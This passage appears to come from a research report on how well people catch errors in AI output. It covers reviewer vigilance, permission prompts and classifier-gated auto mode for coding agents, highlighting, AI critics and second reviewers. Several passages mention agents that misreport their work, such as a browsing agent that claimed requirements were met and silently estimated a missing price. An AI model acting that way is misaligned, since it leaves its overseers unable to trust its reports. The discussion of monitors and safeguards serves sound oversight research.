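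(1 − h) × a × (h − A) > h × (1 − a) × (1 − h − B)

The left side is the gain when the first person is wrong and the AI is right. The tiebreaker sides with the AI with probability h, while someone who sees the advice adopts it with probability A. The right side is the loss when the first person is right and the AI is wrong.

| People right without help (h) | Correct advice adopted (A) | Wrong advice adopted (B) | More accurate with an AI that is right 77% of the time |
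|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 20% | Tiebreaker, by 7 points |
| 51% | 70% | 50% | Showing the advice, by 7 points |

The first row uses the paper's average values for A and B, but its h is invented. The second row is invented, but something similar happened in practice. When the AI also explained its advice, the tiebreaker did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. The three worse results all came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

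The procedure needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. It makes sense to save the best people for that role, since the weakest third of participants did 17 points better with a tiebreaker from the strongest third than when they saw the advice. The first person also has to do the task from scratch. That is feasible for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claim matches its source. But two independently written programs can differ in many harmless ways, so a disagreement between them is weak evidence that either is wrong.

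### Questions that copying can't answer

A reviewer can answer "Is this correct?" without reading anything. According to Trattner's Verification Learning Theory, people always check if the task requires it, so answering a better question would require information that isn't in the AI's output.

Suppose an agent changes the code for an online shop's delivery charges. The shop's rule is that delivery is free for orders of $50 or more and costs $5 for smaller ones, but the agent has written the condition as "more than 50". Its note, "Free delivery over $50, all tests pass", looks fine. The review software finds the number 50 in the changed code and asks what the shop's rule charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50. The reviewer reads the rule and types $0. The software runs the code only after the reviewer has answered, then shows the reviewer's $0 beside the code's $5.

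Here the reviewer didn't have to think of the test, which seems to have been the hard part for many participants in the coding-agent experiment. But questions taken from the code can't reveal what the agent left out. If the code contains nothing about refunds, the questions won't cover them, so the software would also need questions based on the requirements.

Software for reviewing summaries could hide some of the figures and ask the reviewer to fill them in from the source. Suppose an AI writes that complaints fell by 21% after a change of supplier, when the source gives 12%. The reviewer sees "complaints fell by __%" and can only guess the number without opening the source. If they type 12, the mismatch exposes the error. If one of 20 figures is wrong, hiding five at random will include it 25% of the time. At a minute per figure, checking five takes five minutes instead of the 20 needed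 to check them all. To catch omissions, the software could ask which conditions the source attaches to its conclusion before showing the summary.

Nobody seems to have tested either design. The closest experiment is Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues' *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted one error in three of the five. Before giving their final verdict, one group picked out the assumptions behind each step of the plan from a list. Another group considered what would happen if a step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

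The researchers conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. People who answered them missed fewer errors than people who answered "what if" questions, but the difference from the group with no questions was not statistically significant. The assumption group was also the most accurate before the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. After the adjustment, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumption questions as with none, and the paper doesn't resolve this contradiction. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the people who answered them missed the most errors.

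These questions may have done little because people could answer them from the AI's own plan. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions likewise prompted people to think more critically, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. It also matters who writes the questions. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4o write the ones about assumptions, and an AI that misunderstands a task may write questions that miss its mistake. GPT-4's research suggestions in Recchia and colleagues' study had a similar weakness.

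### Planted errors with immediate feedback

Planted errors can train reviewers as well as measure how much they miss. A reviewer who learns immediately that they accepted one has a fresh memory of what errors look like and a reason to expect more.

The best evidence comes from image searches, where Wolfe and colleagues' short bursts of common targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. Among new airport screeners, the benefit of a set with many threats lasted into the next set, but the experiment ended there, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would have lasted until the next day. Airports' records of planted threats include no comparison with screeners who don't see them, so they can't show that the practice improves detection.

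When errors are rare, feedback on every item tends to make people more reluctant to reject items. Feedback only on planted errors should avoid this, because every message is about an error.

The closest thing to a trial on AI output is the coding-agent experiment, in which participants did better in the second round after seeing their results from the first. The experiment had no comparison group that didn't see its results, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

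Raising prevalence this way also adds a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 10 errors, and a reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 1 catches half of them. Raising the share of wrong outputs to 10% takes 100 probes. If the reviewer's criterion responds to prevalence about as much as the radiologists' did, it falls by roughly 0.23. The reviewer then catches an average of 5.9 of the 10 real errors instead of 5, but rejects about 15 more correct outputs and has 100 extra outputs to review. This estimate leaves out any benefit from practice or a fresher memory, but those benefits would have to be large to justify the work unless a miss was very harmful. If the effect lasted all day, a burst of 20 outputs at the start of the day, half of them wrong, would take a fifth of the extra reviewing.

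### Approval prompts for agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A 97% approval rate could mean that people click without reading, or that they read carefully and 97% of the commands were fine. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may read plans more carefully than commands, but someone may also reject a plan only because they have changed their mind about what they want.

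Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest thing so far to a measured vigilance decrement in people reviewing AI output, but Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers rejected at each stage, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

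The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with real projects. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the experiment to support replacing most prompts with an automated check.

Frequent permission prompts lead people to turn them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing the agent to run at least some shell commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

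With auto mode, Claude no longer asks the user about most actions. It reads files and edits those inside the project without any check, and an AI classifier judges riskier actions in two stages. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed. The user has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Both stages together blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The miss rates come from 52 real cases, so the true rate for both stages could be from about 9% to 30%.

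A classifier like this could also determine when to ask a person. The table applies Anthropic's rates to 10,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous.

| When the software asks | Prompts | Dangerous actions among them | Share of prompts that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Actions flagged by the first stage | About 860 | 9.3 | 1.1% |
| Actions flagged by both stages | About 48 | 8.3 | 17% |

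With 48 prompts, the reviewer has time to read each one, and dangerous actions are no longer rare. The reviewer never sees the 1.7 dangerous actions that the classifier misses. But if people catch only 13.6% of dangerous actions when asked about every action, the shorter list is better as long as they catch more than about a sixth of the dangerous actions on it. That seems likely, but Anthropic's published figures don't compare people who get few prompts with people who get many.

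Blocking the flagged actions automatically may be better still. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. The testers rejected only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and an AI model graded the harm.

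Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes infrastructure changes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches back to step-by-step review when the agent's work affects other teams. This is only one person's habit, but it saves his attention for mistakes that would be hard to undo.

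### Breaks, batches and workload

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends several ways to organise review so that people stay alert. It is a position paper with no trials, and the proposals below all appear to be untested on AI output.

| Proposal | How it might help | Evidence from elsewhere | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | Attention recovers | Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour | Less reviewing time, and reviewers lose their place |
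| Rotation between tasks, or between work with and without AI | Variety, and practice at the underlying skill | Mixed results on whether variety prevents the decrement | Slower work without the AI |
| Sharing a long task between several people | Nobody has to watch for too long | Little that applies directly | The next person may not know what has already happened |
| Reviewing related actions as a batch | Reviewers see how the actions fit together | None for batching itself | One click can approve many errors |

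Breaks can't help much if people miss most errors from the beginning. Even if breaks had kept Anthropic's testers catching dangerous commands at their early-session rate, the testers would still have missed about 83% of them. Mackworth's schedule of half an hour on and half an hour off would also halve the time spent reviewing.

Batches have a clearer advantage for code. If an agent renames a function in 30 files, the reviewer learns very little from 30 separate prompts but can see from a single list of the changes whether the agent missed a file. However, people who expect few errors tend to stop searching early, so the changes at the end of a long list may get little attention. Nobody seems to know how long a batch can be before this outweighs the advantage. Batches also suit only actions that the reviewer can undo or that the software holds back until someone approves them, because reviewing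 a database deletion after it has happened is too late to prevent it.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose adjusting the number of reviews to how busy the reviewer is. Their example is a submarine technician who operates the combat systems and also reviews an AI's explanations of alerts from nearly a thousand networked devices. The software would estimate the technician's workload from readings the submarine already produces. For example, more than 15 nearby vessels or at least three manoeuvres in an hour would count as a high load.

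For each alert, the software would decide whether to handle it automatically, ask the technician to check only the riskiest step, ask for a full review, or pass it to experts on shore. It would show fewer low-value alerts when the technician was busy. Because an attack could do the most damage at those times, the software would track the submarine's exposure to attack separately. If communication links were open, it would lower the threshold for showing an alert, even when the technician was busy.

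The software would also keep every hidden alert for a later audit and regularly send the technician some cases it could have handled itself, so that the technician doesn't get used to leaving everything to the AI. Conklin and colleagues propose this as a design and call its main assumption, that such readings predict how well people review, a hypothesis. If the readings predict no more than the AI's own confidence does, the software could rank alerts by risk alone and ignore how busy the technician is.

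## Interfaces that make errors easier to find

Many reviewers in the coding-agent experiment checked the wrong evidence. An interface could help such reviewers by pointing them to the right evidence, but anything it makes more prominent competes for attention with everything else on the screen, as the SEEV model predicts.

| What the interface adds | Where it directs attention | What it can draw attention away from |
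|---|---|---|
| Highlights on suspect parts | The marked words or areas | Errors in unmarked parts |
| Sources and supporting facts | Evidence the AI used | Evidence the AI ignored or never found |
| A summary of an agent's actions | The plan and the reported steps | Mistakes within a step, and places the agent never looked |
| An AI critic's comments | The listed problems | Unlisted problems, especially omissions |

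### Highlighting

The clearest figures for marked and unmarked errors come from a study of image inspection. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. In each one, 30 people had up to five seconds to decide whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty bar. A simulated AI gave its verdict first. In half of the trials, each "faulty" verdict came with a red box marking the supposed fault, but some boxes were in the wrong place.

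| Where the fault was | Caught in experiment 1, without and with boxes | Caught in experiment 2, without and with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the box | 81% → 95% | 67% → 98% |
| Elsewhere, with the box on a sound bar | 83% → 73% | 71% → 46% |
| In a mould the AI called "okay", so no box | 77% → 74% | 57% → 49% |

The second experiment used only the type of fault that was hardest to see, which increased both the benefit of correct boxes and the harm of wrong ones. The changes in the last row could be due to chance. In the middle row, the AI's verdict of "faulty" was correct, so people could have got every case right by agreeing with it. But many apparently saw a sound bar inside the box and concluded that the whole mould was fine.

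Eye tracking suggests that people missed the unmarked fault mostly because they didn't look at it. In the second experiment, a misplaced box cut the time they spent searching the rest of the mould from 2.6 to 1.6 seconds. They looked at the fault in 54% of these cases, compared with 75% without boxes. If they had recognised the faults they looked at as often as they did without boxes, looking less often would alone have lowered the catch rate from 71% to about 51%, which is most of the drop. Few people stopped searching altogether, and search times varied widely.

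The boxes still helped overall, because about four in five boxes on faulty moulds were in the right place. Based on the gains and losses from the second experiment, highlighting increases the number of faults caught as long as more than about 45% of those boxes are correctly placed.

That calculation assumes that marked and unmarked errors would be equally easy to find without help, which may not be true of AI output. Suppose a tool marks 50 of 100 errors, and that without the marks reviewers would have caught 45 of those 50 but only 20 of the others. If the marks raise the 45 to 49 but cut the 20 by a third, to about 13, reviewers catch about 62 errors instead of 65. A tool that marks obvious mistakes could therefore do harm even if every mark is correct. However, reviewers with more than five seconds might search the rest of the output more thoroughly.

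A common form of highlighting marks the words to which the language model gave a low probability. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared this with two other displays of uncertainty. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web. The last two columns below convert the results to d′ and c.

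| Display | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 48% | 17% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| One score for the whole answer | 45% | 23% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 48% | 18% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Uncertain words marked in red | 43% | 11% | 1.02 | 0.70 |

None of the displays significantly changed how often people were right. The red marks made people agree with the AI more often overall, a statistically significant difference. They seem to have raised the criterion without improving sensitivity much. (The paper also reports slightly different rates, which give almost identical d′ values for the marked and plain answers.) A few red words may make the rest of an answer look safe. A word's probability is also a poor guide to truth, since a model can split probability between two synonyms and still assign a high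 probability to a false date.

People who saw scores for each reasoning step opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less often. They may have learned enough from the step-by-step display that they no longer felt a need for outside evidence.

### Sources and records of an agent's work

Highlights can also show where an answer's facts came from. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and some of them saw highlights linking facts in the answer to the same facts in the question. These students took an average of 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 seconds for the others. They accepted more of the correct answers (84% compared with 79%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (55% compared with 72%).

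If 5% of answers were wrong, the highlights would prevent about 54 false alarms and cause about 9 more misses per 1,000 answers. They would also save time, so they could be a good choice unless a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The highlights show that a number appears in the question, which reviewers can easily mistake for evidence that the answer uses it correctly.

Records of an agent's work raise the same problem on a larger scale, because an agent may take dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

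The first study used the agent's ordinary display, which lists its steps beside screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent's most common error was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find one. It did this six times, and only three of the users noticed. Participants also complained that the record was long and repetitive.

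The researchers then tried three shorter displays. People judged finished tasks and could still open the full record.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong results caught | Correct results accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

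Each display was tested with different tasks, so a display may have done better partly because its errors were easier to find. But the participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. Those who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A step in a sensible plan can be carried out badly, and a diagram of the plan won't show that. One participant also objected to the agent's choice of sources: "We can only validate by the path they go through".

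In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to the relevant step and screenshot. Participants judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the results were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% |
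| Average time per judgement | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they caught an error (out of 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they rightly accepted a result | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but it doesn't seem to have helped them find more. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display. The small rise in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms.

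The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary display, people were less confident when they missed an error than when they rightly accepted a result, so an employer could have sent the low-confidence acceptances to someone else to check. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases. There were only 11 misses with each display, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

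The ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Software could avoid this by withholding the tick until an independent test has passed. The list of assumptions seems more promising because it shows choices a reviewer might not think to question, such as whether the family lives locally. Participants also wanted to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find. That information could have revealed that the youth price was an estimate.

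### AI critics

An AI critic looks for errors and describes them to the reviewer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code, partly by having people insert bugs and describe them. When the code contained errors that a language model had made naturally, human raters preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases.

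The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. Critics don't always help people judge AI output, as Recchia and colleagues found with GPT-4's research suggestions.

More recent critics find many errors, but the ones they all miss tend to be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements that the study was preregistered and that it reported every measure, and no system flagged that they were missing.

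Litvak didn't measure false positives, which reviewers would have to spend time checking. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. At two minutes per comment, a reviewer would need an hour and 42 minutes to assess the comments on one paper. The eleven systems in the comparison made about 3,600 comments in total, many of them presumably duplicates. Without knowing how many were wrong, an editor can't tell whether pooling the systems would save reviewers work or add to it.

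An AI also judged whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. The tests took place between March and June 2026, so newer models may catch more. He didn't test human reviewers, with or without the comments. If a list of comments works like a highlight, people who read it may search less for errors it leaves out. A separate checklist of what a paper should contain could counteract this when the error is an omission.

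### Second reviewers

Adding another person seems a simple way to catch what the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If their misses are correlated, the share is:

both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here m is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If m is 30% and ρ is 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%, of the errors. The second reviewer then catches only 35% of the errors that the first one missed, instead of the 70% expected if their misses were uncorrelated.

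Reviewers tend to miss the same errors partly because some errors are hard for everyone to find. In the first chocolate experiment, people missed 4% of air bubbles but 45% of fractures. Across all six fault types, such differences would produce a correlation of about 0.13 between two inspectors' misses, even if they missed faults of each type independently. The silent defects in the coding-agent experiment give a correlation of about 0.14. At that correlation, two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors would together leave 12% uncaught.

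The true correlation is probably higher, because the difficulty of the errors is not the only reason two reviewers miss the same ones. After a long run of correct outputs, both will remember the last error less clearly and expect few more. They may both accept a near match such as "apixaban" for "rivaroxaban", or stop reading before the end of a long report. If they use the same interface, a misplaced highlight can mislead them both. The second reviewer may also take less care because someone else has already approved the output.

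Litvak's results show how much correlated misses can limit even a large group of systems. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, all eleven would have missed about one error in 6,500. They actually all missed 7 in 100.

Giving two reviewers different jobs should help more than giving them the same one. One reviewer could compare the figures with their sources while the other, without seeing the first reviewer's verdict, checks the report against a list of what it must contain. Changing only the order of the cases may achieve little, since it made no clear difference in the English mammogram trial. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs and either can block one, up to 10% of correct outputs will be blocked.

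### When automated checking can replace human skill

A good automated checker may let an employer manage with less skilled reviewers. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use signal detection theory to work out when this is so. They assume that a person's evidence and the checker's evidence are independent. The squares of their d′ values then add up:

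d′² = B + K + G

B is what people could detect without special training, K is the contribution of their skill, and G is the square of the checker's own d′. If the employer tolerates a fixed false-alarm rate α, the share of errors caught is:

detection rate = Φ(d′ − a), where a = z(1 − α)

Suppose the employer wants to catch 90% of errors with false alarms on 5% of correct outputs. That requires a d′ of 2.93, which is a total of 8.56 when squared. If B is 0.25, people working alone need a skill of 8.31. A checker with a d′ of 2.5 contributes 6.25, which reduces the skill they need to 2.06, about a quarter of what they would need alone.

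A good checker also makes further training less worthwhile. With no checker, raising K from 1 to 2 increases the detection rate from 30% to 44%. With a checker whose d′ is 4, it increases the rate only from 99.4% to 99.6%. Gan and Gan prove that better checking reduces the benefit of extra skill whenever:

d′² − a × d′ + 1 > 0

This is always true if the tolerated false-alarm rate is above 2.28%. With a stricter limit, weak evidence seldom justifies a rejection, and one weak source can make another more useful. For example, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, with B and K both at 0.25, another unit of skill adds 8.3 percentage points to the detection rate, or 9.3 with a poor checker whose d′ is 1. But once the checker and untrained people together catch at least half of the errors, a better checker again makes skill less valuable.

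Problems arise when the checker stops working. Gan and Gan simulated employers who decide how much skill to maintain by weighing its cost against the harm from missed errors.

| Checker's own d′ | Human skill kept (K) | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 2.5 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
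| 4 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The employer with the best checker does worst when the checker fails, but still misses the fewest errors in the long run (8.8%, versus 15.0% with the worst checker). Letting skills decline can therefore be sensible if failures are rare and errors during them are no worse than at other times. These numbers depend on invented costs and rates of forgetting.

Retraining people after a failure may come too late. If reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and retraining takes four periods to take effect, they need to start with 37% more skill than the minimum. In the meantime, an employer could accept more false alarms. Raising the tolerated rate from 5% to 20% would increase the worst figure in the table from 21.5% to 50.6%.

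The model's independence assumption is its weakest point. If a checker catches most wrong figures but no omissions, its G for omissions is zero, so it can't replace any of the skill needed to find them. An employer who looked only at the overall catch rate might stop training reviewers to find omissions.

People may also use the checker's evidence poorly, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did with their aid. If someone with an unaided d′ of 2 had a similar shortfall, an aid with a d′ of 3 would raise their squared d′ by less than 3, instead of by 9.

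Gan and Gan suggest testing reviewers on planted errors with and without the checker, and testing the checker alone. If reviewers with the checker do worse than the two separate results combined would predict, the checker's evidence overlaps with theirs or they are using it badly. With 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, which is small enough to detect a large loss of skill but not a gradual one.

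Some jobs already require regular practice. Licensed operators of US nuclear reactors, for example, must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep their active status. An employer could similarly require reviewers to do a minimum amount of reviewing without the checker, and base that minimum on how many errors they still catch on their own.
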